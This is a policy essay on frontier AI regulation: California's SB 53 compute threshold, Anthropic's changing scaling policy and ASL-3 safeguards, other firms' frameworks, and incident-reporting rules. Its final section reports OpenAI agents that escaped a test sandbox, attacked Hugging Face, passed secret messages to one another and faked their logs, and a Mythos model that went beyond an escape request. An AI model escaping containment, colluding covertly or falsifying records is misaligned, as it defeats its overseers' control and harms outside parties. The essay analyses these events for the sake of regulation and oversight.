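A reasonable argument for the third change is that deciding which companies a law applies to is a large power, and developers may prefer that elected legislators make that decision in public. But a recommendation changes nothing until the legislature passes another bill, and an ordinary California bill passed in 2027 takes effect in January 2028. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* had called for a way to update thresholds and replace the metrics altogether. SB 1047 and the July draft of SB 53 at least gave an official the power to update the thresholds.

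The committee noted in its analysis that, as training becomes more efficient, a model capable of catastrophic harm may need less compute, and added that the department may recommend definitions based on capability. In *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the law firm Orrick described the yearly review as a response to the opposite concern, "scope creep", since more models could cross a fixed threshold as computing improved and investment grew.

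The committee's analysis gives four examples of modern frontier models, but at least two of them were below the threshold when it was written and so were not frontier models under the bill. One is Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Six months before the analysis, according to a note that Willison (2025) posted, Anthropic had said that this model would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Another is DeepSeek's R1. Its base model uses 37 billion parameters at each step and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which by the usual formula comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or a thirtieth of the threshold.

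### Anthropic's disclosure

Anthropic also said in 2025 that its future models would be much bigger. But in early December 2026, co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and that some of these were at the frontier.

If that is right, SB 53 fails by its own standard. The law requires the Department of Technology to keep the definition of a frontier model accurate "so that it applies to foundation models at the frontier", but in 2026 the definition left out some frontier models from Anthropic, one of the leading developers. For those models, Anthropic had no duty under SB 53 to publish a release report, apply its safety framework or report an incident. The public may still have learned about them through voluntary reports, since Anthropic published a long safety report on Claude Opus 4 before any American law required one. But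 SB 53 was supposed to make such reporting mandatory, because voluntary reports had been uneven.

The disclosure also weakens the case for raising the European threshold to 10^26. Erben and colleagues favoured that number because they wanted to single out the 10 or 20 most advanced models. A threshold that misses some of those models does this poorly, even if it captures a manageable number.

McCandlish did not give a total for each model, so it is unclear how far the legislature would have to lower the threshold to cover each one. A slight cut would cover a model at 9 × 10^25 FLOP, but covering one at 2 × 10^25 would take a fivefold cut. A model at 8 × 10^24 would fall below even a threshold of 10^25. Outsiders' estimates from benchmark scores are too rough to supply the missing totals with much confidence.

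He also didn't say how Anthropic counts. SB 53 mentions the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material modifications. It doesn't mention compute used to write artificial training data, which the European Commission generally includes. Take the example from the previous section, in which a company trains a model, has it write practice problems and then trains it further on the best ones, and make every step ten times larger:

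| Step | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Main training run | 9.0 × 10^25 |
| Further training on the best practice problems | 0.3 × 10^25 |
| Total without writing the problems | 9.3 × 10^25 |
| Writing the problems | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Total with writing the problems | 1.03 × 10^26 |

The same model is above 10^26 FLOP by the European method and below it if California counts only the steps that SB 53 names. Some Claude models could be in a similar position. This seems unlikely to explain most of them, but nobody outside the company can tell without the totals.

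Anthropic had been asking for a lower threshold since June 2026. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes federal rules for models above 10^25 FLOP whose developers earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a well-funded start-up with no product, which SB 53 puts in its lower tier. The revenue test is narrower than California's because it counts only AI revenue. A retailer with large sales and a small AI division could therefore train a model above 10^25 FLOP and stay outside the rules.

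McCandlish's evidence supports a policy his company already wanted. But the change would put more of Anthropic's own models under regulation, which makes the disclosure more credible than a claim about a rival would be. Critics suspect that Anthropic's proposals would entrench the biggest companies. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) that the company tries to design rules that slow frontier developers and give smaller competitors an advantage. The company tests in the June proposal are consistent with that, though they don't show whether the rules would work as intended.

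### The case for keeping the threshold high

People who want to keep the threshold as it is can agree with everything McCandlish said. The legislature stated in SB 53 that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It also acknowledged that their models might one day pose catastrophic risks, and that new legislation might then be needed. On this view, the legislature knowingly accepted that the law would miss some models in order to keep it narrow.

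Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for relying on disclosure and incident reports instead of technical requirements or approval before release, which leaves companies free to experiment. The foundation also has concerns about the definition of a frontier model, so supporting a narrow law need not mean supporting the 10^26 FLOP threshold. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

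The burden argument is strong against lowering California's threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP and changing nothing else. A start-up with $50 million in revenue would then become a frontier developer by training a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost about $21 million at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices. The start-up would have to publish release reports, report incidents and protect whistleblowers.

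Anthropic's version would exempt this start-up unless it spent more than $1 billion on research and development. For large developers, the burden of a lower threshold depends on the duties that come with it. Under SB 53, they can put the required information in the technical documents they already publish with a new model, so covering a few more models would add little work. Anthropic's proposal would also require independent evaluation and tight security, and would let the government block a dangerous release, so a needlessly low threshold would burden them more. California may be heading the same way, since the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends state safety standards and mandatory outside testing.

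The other main reason to keep 10^26 is uniformity. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that AI rules across jurisdictions have converged on similar methods but still differ over whom they cover. California and New York agree on coverage, largely because Hochul's amendments copied California's definitions. If only California lowered its threshold to 10^25, a large developer with a model at 5 × 10^25 FLOP would have to publish a risk report under California's law but not New York's.

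That would probably be a minor nuisance. The two states already give developers different deadlines for reporting the same incident, and a company can satisfy both by meeting the stricter one. Developers that sell general-purpose models in Europe already have to check their compute against 10^25 FLOP, so a lower American threshold would require little new measurement from them.

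## Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards and other if-then commitments

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but lets them decide which capabilities count as dangerous. Several leading companies had already set capability thresholds voluntarily. Anthropic's are the most useful to study because the company has switched on safeguards under its policy, explained why, and later rewritten much of the policy.

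### Karnofsky's proposal

Holden Karnofsky's 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, sets out the idea of an if-then commitment. A company commits to delay releasing a model, or to stop developing it, if the model reaches a stated capability before the promised safeguards are ready.

Karnofsky's main example is a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The commitment has four parts:

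- **Capability.** The model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Karnofsky calls this a tripwire.
- **Test.** The company checks whether its models are close to the tripwire.
- **Safeguards.** The company releases the model only in forms from which a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice. It also protects the model's weights (its parameters) so that terrorists are very unlikely to steal them.
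- **Halt.** A company that can't manage this doesn't release the model, or even keep a copy of it.

People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still accept the same if-then commitment. Someone who expects a dangerous capability next year expects the safeguards to start then, while a sceptic expects little more than testing.

Testing is the hard part, because nobody can safely run the ideal experiment, which would ask novices to build a weapon, half with the model's help and half without. Researchers could instead give novices laboratory tasks with a harmless germ, but that is slow and expensive. In 2024 most tests were much simpler, such as having the model answer biology questions, which is easier than advising someone who is building a real weapon.

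Easy tests are better at showing that a model is safe than that it is dangerous. A model that can't answer the questions would make a poor adviser, but one that answers them all might still be unable to guide a novice through months of laboratory work. A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get the model's best performance and the model didn't recognise the test and hold back.

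### Why the warning level is lower than the danger level

Companies test their models only occasionally, and safeguards take time to build. Karnofsky therefore proposes requiring the safeguards when tests suggest that a model is near the tripwire, before it clearly has the capability.

The size of the buffer depends on how often the company tests. Suppose it measures progress in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Three times the compute with algorithms three times as efficient gives nine times the effective compute. Suppose models become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute and the company tests after every fourfold increase. The worst case is a model that barely passes one test and then grows fourfold before the next.

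| Safety margin | Warning level | Model that just passes | Next test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixfold | 100 | 99 | 396 | Warning comes before the danger level |
| Threefold | 200 | 199 | 796 | Model is already dangerous |

The margin has to be larger than the growth in effective compute between tests, and the excess determines how much time is left to build safeguards. With the sixfold margin, effective compute can still grow by about half after the second test. At Anthropic's illustrative rate of ninefold growth a year, that takes about ten weeks. If two years' growth happened in one, it would take about five.

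Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, had a fourfold test interval and a sixfold margin. Anthropic's log of policy updates (2026) records that in October 2024 the company admitted its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the margin, and that its methods couldn't predict one with confidence. It had also finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. The new policy replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates and lengthened the three-month interval to six months, which Anthropic said would prevent rushed, lower-quality testing.

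Three days matter little. Losing the margin matters more, because without a number an outsider can't check whether the warning level is low enough.

### The decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Until May 2025, all its models had ASL-2 safeguards, such as training to refuse dangerous requests. ASL-3 safeguards were meant for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

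Under the policy, Anthropic had to apply the higher level if a model reached this threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. As with the European presumption at 10^25 FLOP, doubt counted against the developer, but here Anthropic assessed its own models.

The company's previous leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had stayed at ASL-2. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, mentions three kinds of biological test that Anthropic ran on it: trials of how much the model helped novices, tests of whether it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions. Anthropic judged the model to be safely below the threshold but noticed some improvement on tasks related to biological weapons.

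Claude Opus 4 did clearly better. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that it was stronger on virus acquisition tasks and at using tools over many steps, and that it behaved more worryingly when experts probed it. Some outside testers reported that it was different in kind from any model they had tested. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, improved only modestly and did not come near the threshold. The report describes these results without giving scores, which are in the model's system card, the technical document that accompanies a release.

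Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had the dangerous capability, but it had not proved that the model did. It said it was still investigating when it released the model. The company might return to ASL-2 if the investigation cleared Opus 4.

Anthropic also had reasons besides the test results. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had decided to put the stronger safeguards on its next most advanced model even if it hadn't yet found them necessary. It wanted to have them ready in time and to start learning from any problems with them. This was sensible, but it makes the case weaker evidence that a test result can force a reluctant company to act.

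### What Anthropic switched on

The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read users' messages and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of harmful information as it appears. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of prohibited, harmless and borderline requests.

The classifiers mainly target "universal jailbreaks", ways of prompting a model that reliably get past its defences. Experts told Anthropic that AI would mostly help weapon-builders through repeated assistance over a long period, so a single leaked fact matters less than a method that works every time. Anthropic doesn't try to stop people from learning the chemical formula for sarin, although the classifiers often block it anyway.

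Slower monitoring systems support the classifiers by looking for attacks that got through, and outsiders can earn rewards for reporting jailbreaks. Anthropic aims to strengthen the classifiers within days or weeks of discovering a successful attack. Vetted organisations can get exemptions for legitimate work.

Anthropic protects the model weights with more than 100 security controls. One requires two people to authorise access to the weights. The company also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Because the weight files are very large, a thief would have to copy them out slowly or cause a conspicuous surge in traffic.

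These measures use some computing power and block some innocent requests, and the model may turn out not to need them. Anthropic considered these drawbacks acceptable, though it might not have if the safeguards had required it to delay the model by a year.

The company also made the security standard easier to meet. A revision of 14 May 2025 dropped the requirement that ASL-3 security stop any sophisticated insiders from stealing model weights. The previous version had exempted only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users with a jailbreak, and that few employees could steal the weights. That is plausible, but the company narrowed the standard in the same month it first applied ASL-3. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised the company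 for changing an earlier commitment around the time of the release.

Switching a safeguard on doesn't guarantee that it works. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an ai.rud.is blog post about that report, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers. As a result, the company revised its past assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

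### What the 2026 revisions changed

Anthropic replaced most of its policy on 24 February 2026 and amended the new one four times by July. The table compares *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), under which Anthropic released Opus 4, with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December.

| | May 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
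| Central promise | Not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risk acceptable | To carry out a company plan whatever rivals do, and to recommend stricter measures for the whole industry |
| Halt if safeguards aren't ready | Yes | Only in two situations that depend on competitors; otherwise optional |
| Weapons covered by the thresholds | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Chemical, biological |
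| Thresholds for automated AI research | Automating entry-level research work; dramatic acceleration of progress | Replacing the whole research staff at competitive cost, or doubling the pace of progress |
| ASL-3 safeguards | In use | Still in use; the company will "maintain or improve" them |
| Safeguards for more dangerous models | Higher safety levels, largely undefined | A strong argument that risk is contained |
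| Regular public reports | On capabilities and safeguards | Overall risk report every three to six months, and a list of safety goals |

Anthropic also kept an officer responsible for the policy and a channel for staff to report violations. The board must still approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. In April 2026, the trust gained the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

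The biggest loss is the unconditional halt. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in two cases. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and this promise lapses if Anthropic loses its lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, in which case it will match them. Neither promise applies if Anthropic is level with several rivals and one of them is careless. A halt would arguably be hardest to keep in that situation, though the public might also want one most then. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

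Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for the rewrite. The first is that capability thresholds turned out to be less clear than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can't make a strong argument that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such a study ends.

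The second reason is that governments had moved slowly on AI safety, and the third is that Anthropic might not be able to meet the higher standards alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need government help. Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

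The argument behind all this is that if a careful company pauses while its competitors continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses influence and the ability to do safety research on the best models. This is reasonable, but its rivals could use the same argument, and if every company did, none would pause.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow. But it raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. It calls the new reports valuable, though it notes that they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

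The safety goals have produced at least one result. Anthropic aimed to build, by January 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as all the participants in its reward programme combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished in October 2026. However, Anthropic assessed its own success, and it never made the goal a condition for releasing a model.

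### The research threshold in November 2026

The clearest test of the new policy so far concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic considers this threshold met if, among other conditions, it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier pace, and if automation could plausibly account for much of the change. Because expected improvement counts, the threshold can be met on the basis of a forecast, before the company has a model to test.

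Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". It revised the definition in April and again in July, when it specified that AI progress at a constant or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI's help.

METR has reviewed Anthropic's judgements twice. In February, Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low, but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

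Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. In the securities filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based its decision on future models and its overall rate of progress, not on current models. The day before, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

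Under the old policy, a company that reached a threshold without the required safeguards had to stop. The new policy sets less definite consequences. Anthropic must get an outside review of any risk report that covers a model above the threshold and leaves out important information. It also plans to keep and analyse records of all its critical AI development work, among other measures.

At the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safeguards could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that the first stage of training Anthropic's next model would start at least six weeks late, in January instead of November.

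In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive presents the company's recent steps as voluntary moves towards the laws he wants. The pause on its next model's release therefore seems to be a management decision more than the automatic result of an if-then commitment. The pause does show that a leading company can withstand at least a short delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news.

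### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the other companies

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three types of risk: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In the first category, a model is High if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021. It is Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human help.

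The thresholds apply at different times. Under version 2 of the framework, as quoted by METR, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and security controls while it develops one. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The timing matters because companies use their models internally first. OpenAI has described an early version of its deep research tool, before safeguards, as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which is very close to its definition of High.

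The fixed 2021 baseline is a good feature. If OpenAI instead compared each new model with the tools available at the time, small improvements could add up to a dangerous capability without any one of them crossing the threshold.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework sets thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, for misuse, automated AI research and misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend). The company derives each level by working out how a model could cause severe harm and what minimum capabilities that would take. For weapons, a model reaches the first level if the help it gives people with low to medium resources increases the expected harm "at severe scale". This threshold leaves more to judgement than OpenAI's equivalent.

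In 2024, Karnofsky noted that Google DeepMind's first framework didn't specify which safeguards went with which level, and the company decided case by case. The company could also add further protocols, such as more precise early warning tests, instead of halting.

METR's comparison covers twelve companies' policies as of December 2025. It records whether each policy contains certain elements, without grading them. The table groups the elements by the parts of an if-then commitment.

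| Part | Element | Policies with it | Policies without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Test | Effort to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Test | Timing of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Safeguards | Protection of weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards | Limits on deployment | 12 | None |
| Halt | Conditions for stopping deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
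| Halt | Conditions for stopping development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |

Only the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft have all seven elements. Anthropic's inclusion is based on version 2.2 of its policy, which it replaced two months later. Every company promises some safeguards, but a third don't say when they would stop developing a model.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues from the nonprofit SaferAI scored the same twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

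Low scores are not surprising, because a perfect score would mean matching what the researchers expect of industries with decades of practice. Their second benchmark, which is more informative, is the 54 percent that a company would score if it adopted the best practice found at any of the twelve on each criterion. The companies could therefore do much better without inventing anything.

The policies are weakest in areas that directly affect triggers. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds rely on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions. Most policies use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like a pause. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring involves judgement and that they assessed documents rather than behaviour. A company might ignore a detailed policy or act carefully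 despite a vague one.

### How company thresholds become legal duties

SB 53 requires large developers to have a framework describing the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear.

Suppose one company writes that it will not release a model that helps novices make biological weapons until outside testers have failed to jailbreak it. Another writes that it may consider extra testing as appropriate. If both release such a model without outside tests, probably only the first has broken the law. The law therefore gives companies a reason to promise less, unless regulators, customers or staff press them to promise more.

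The European code of practice sets more conditions. Under the measure METR quotes, companies that sign the code must define measurable levels of risk in terms of model capabilities, including at least one level the model has not yet reached. Companies still choose the levels themselves, but the European Commission can question their choices when it checks whether they comply with the AI Act.

SB 53's threshold of 10^26 FLOP applies here too, so a company's promises about a smaller model may have no legal force in California, however dangerous the model is. A company can also leave its most ambitious promises out of the document it uses to comply with the law. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for SB 53, so a breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy isn't necessarily a breach of the law.

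### Should companies write their own triggers?

One risk of if-then commitments is that a company will move a threshold when one of its models gets close to it. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating entry-level research, but that it was becoming hard to rule out with confidence that it had. Two weeks later, the company adopted a policy without that threshold.

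An innocent explanation is that the main duty survived the change. Crossing the old threshold would have required Anthropic to set out the risks of models pursuing goals of their own, and how it had reduced them. It had already begun to publish such reports voluntarily, and the new policy requires similar analysis in every risk report. But outsiders can no longer find out whether the company would have kept to the old threshold.

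Anthropic at least publishes a log of changes to its commitments. Stelling and colleagues found that several commitments across the industry had weakened without clear justification. They argue that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a weakened commitment without a log and stated reasons. They also warn that companies that measure their risk against competitors' could lower their standards together.

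Companies can reply that nobody else knows enough to write good thresholds, because they see their models months before the public and only they know how fast their research is moving. They can also correct mistakes quickly. Anthropic revised its policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, while the European compute threshold stayed at its 2023 value and California gave up the power to adjust its threshold by regulation. Some of Anthropic's revisions were clear improvements, such as the one that gave its oversight trust a say over outside reviews.

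This is a good argument for letting companies draft thresholds and propose changes, but a weaker one for letting them decide alone whether a model has crossed a threshold. Outsiders can learn enough to judge that if a company gives them access. METR did so in November and reached a different view of the July models from Anthropic's. However, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let it publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers.

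Anthropic doesn't defend the present arrangement as ideal, and its policy recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems and whether that case is good enough.

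## Incident reports: the Hugging Face intrusion and the false police tip

Compute and capability thresholds, when they work, apply before anything has gone wrong, while an incident trigger applies only after an event. Two events in the summer of 2026 cast doubt on the idea that incident triggers are easier to agree on because an event either happened or didn't. AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems, and California said the event fell outside its reporting law. In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false murder tip to a police website, and the company took about two months to detect and report it.

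### What counts as an incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires frontier developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incidents" involving models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

| Event | Harm required |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without permission | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm from that risk |
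| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | None, but the behaviour must show a materially increased catastrophic risk |

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. Damage to intangible property counts, but a fall in a company's share price doesn't.

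These definitions leave a wide gap. On the most natural reading, a developer would not have to report a cyberattack by its AI agent that did $900 million of damage, as long as the attack injured nobody and the agent did not deceive the developer.

New York's RAISE Act defines critical safety incidents in the same way, according to Gluck. Illinois's SB 315 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents. Neither law takes effect until January 2027.

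The EU's AI Act uses a different term, "serious incident". It covers any incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Europe's list therefore has no minimum of 50 victims or a billion dollars in damage. It also includes rights violations that injure nobody, such as unlawful discrimination.

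The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets fixed deadlines for these reports and adds one for serious cybersecurity breaches.

| Rule | Reportable event | Must harm have occurred? | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Yes, except for deception of the developer | Discovering the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
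| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent |
| EU AI Act | Serious incident | Yes | Not specified | "Without undue delay" |
| EU code of practice | Serious incident, including serious cybersecurity breaches | Yes, though a breach may be enough | Becoming aware that the model was involved | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other harms |

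When a reporting deadline starts can matter more than how many days it allows. Suppose an engineer finds signs on 1 March that a model has been faking its monitoring records, and the company confirms this on 20 March. In New York, the signs would probably support a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, so the report would be due on 4 March. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only on 20 March, making the report due on 4 April.

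### What happens to a report

Californian developers report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a confidential portal that the public can also use. A report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Cal OES must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

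If the danger is imminent, SB 53 also requires the developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. It doesn't require the developer to tell the victim.

The public doesn't see the reports either, as they are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the office will send the legislature and governor a yearly summary without names. Publishing a detailed report could help other attackers or reveal trade secrets, but the secrecy means outsiders can't check whether a developer reported a particular event or whether the state did anything about it.

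A large developer that fails to report faces SB 53's usual fine of up to $1 million. New York has the same maximum for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* points out that no equivalent federal duty exists. SB 53 lets California accept compliance with any future federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as its own.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

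OpenAI was testing internally how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks so that it could measure their full ability. The models were confined to an isolated environment, but they got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI says the models were looking for the answers to the test.

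The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. OpenAI later gave limited access to investigators from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. According to Pho's article in Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found a message board where agents left each other secret messages, and 700 joined the attack. The agents also faked parts of their activity logs.

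Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI connected the attack to its own test only days after Hugging Face had stopped it, although OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. An incident law triggered by the developer's discovery would therefore have relied on Hugging Face's security team in this case.

The investigators could not determine what OpenAI should have noticed. Their access covered 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards worked or how it investigated the attack. A report under SB 53 wouldn't have settled the question either, since the law requires only a short description.

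### Which part of California's definition failed

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He did not say which part of the definition the hack did not meet, but the statute's four categories narrow the possibilities.

| Category | What fits | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to weights | Little, since the agents were after test answers | Death or injury, and probably access to a frontier model's weights |
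| Materialised catastrophic risk | An autonomous cyberattack by models that had evaded their developer's control | Harm on a catastrophic scale |
| Loss of control | The agents left the test environment and attacked an outside company | Death or injury |
| Deception of the developer | The agents faked parts of their logs | Perhaps a materially increased catastrophic risk, or perhaps nothing |

The harm requirement alone therefore excludes the hack from the first three categories. No deaths or injuries are known. When OpenAI disclosed its role, it was still unclear whether the agents had taken data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners, but there was no sign of damage near $1 billion.

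The deception category is harder to rule out because it requires no harm. SB 53 excludes the use of deception to subvert the developer's controls only in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". This is narrower than KQED's report that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, and KQED itself says nobody told the models to leave the test environment.

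An earlier case at Anthropic shows where the exception more clearly belongs. In April, a researcher challenged an early version of the company's Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and send a message back, and the model did. A developer that asks for an escape and gets one has learned something about its model's ability, but the model's willingness to follow the request is no surprise. (Mythos then went further than the researcher had asked, so even this case isn't perfectly clean.)

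OpenAI's better argument would be that the deception did not show a materially increased catastrophic risk. The agents were trying to get test answers, and cheating on a test is very different from killing 50 people. But the same agents attacked a company on their own initiative, in large numbers, and hid some of what they were doing. These abilities and habits would make a billion-dollar attack more likely. SB 53 doesn't say how large an increase is "material", so both readings are possible. LawAI, a legal research institute, called it "far from clear" whether the breach triggered the reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois.

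Snow also spoke before METR and Redwood Research published their report in late August. He may not have known about the faked logs, which are the strongest evidence for the deception category.

Model size is a less likely explanation, although SB 53 covers only incidents involving frontier models and "threshold" usually refers to the 10^26 FLOP line. At the same hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the law's thresholds when it passed. Mission Local takes "thresholds" here to mean the level of threat that requires a report. The Office of Emergency Services later told the site that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That defence concerns the type and severity of an incident, and it would be odd if the models had been too small. The Governor of California announced a state report in November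 that recommends wider incident reporting, which also suggests that the definition of an incident was the main problem.

The most likely explanation is that the event lacked the harm that three categories require, and that the state either did not apply the deception category or read it narrowly. This leaves developers a lot of discretion. They decide first whether an event is reportable, and the state can penalise a wrong decision only if the Attorney General sues. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the hack.

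European rules might well have led to a different answer. The code of practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, expressly including cyberattacks, whether or not they cause an injury. OpenAI could reply that the Act's own list of serious incidents has no such category, so a breach must still cause one of the listed harms. Even then, the harm to Hugging Face's property would only have had to be serious, not catastrophic.

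### How the harm requirement got into the law

Part of the harm requirement was added late. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists a September 2025 amendment to SB 53 that limited some kinds of reportable incident to events that had caused actual harm.

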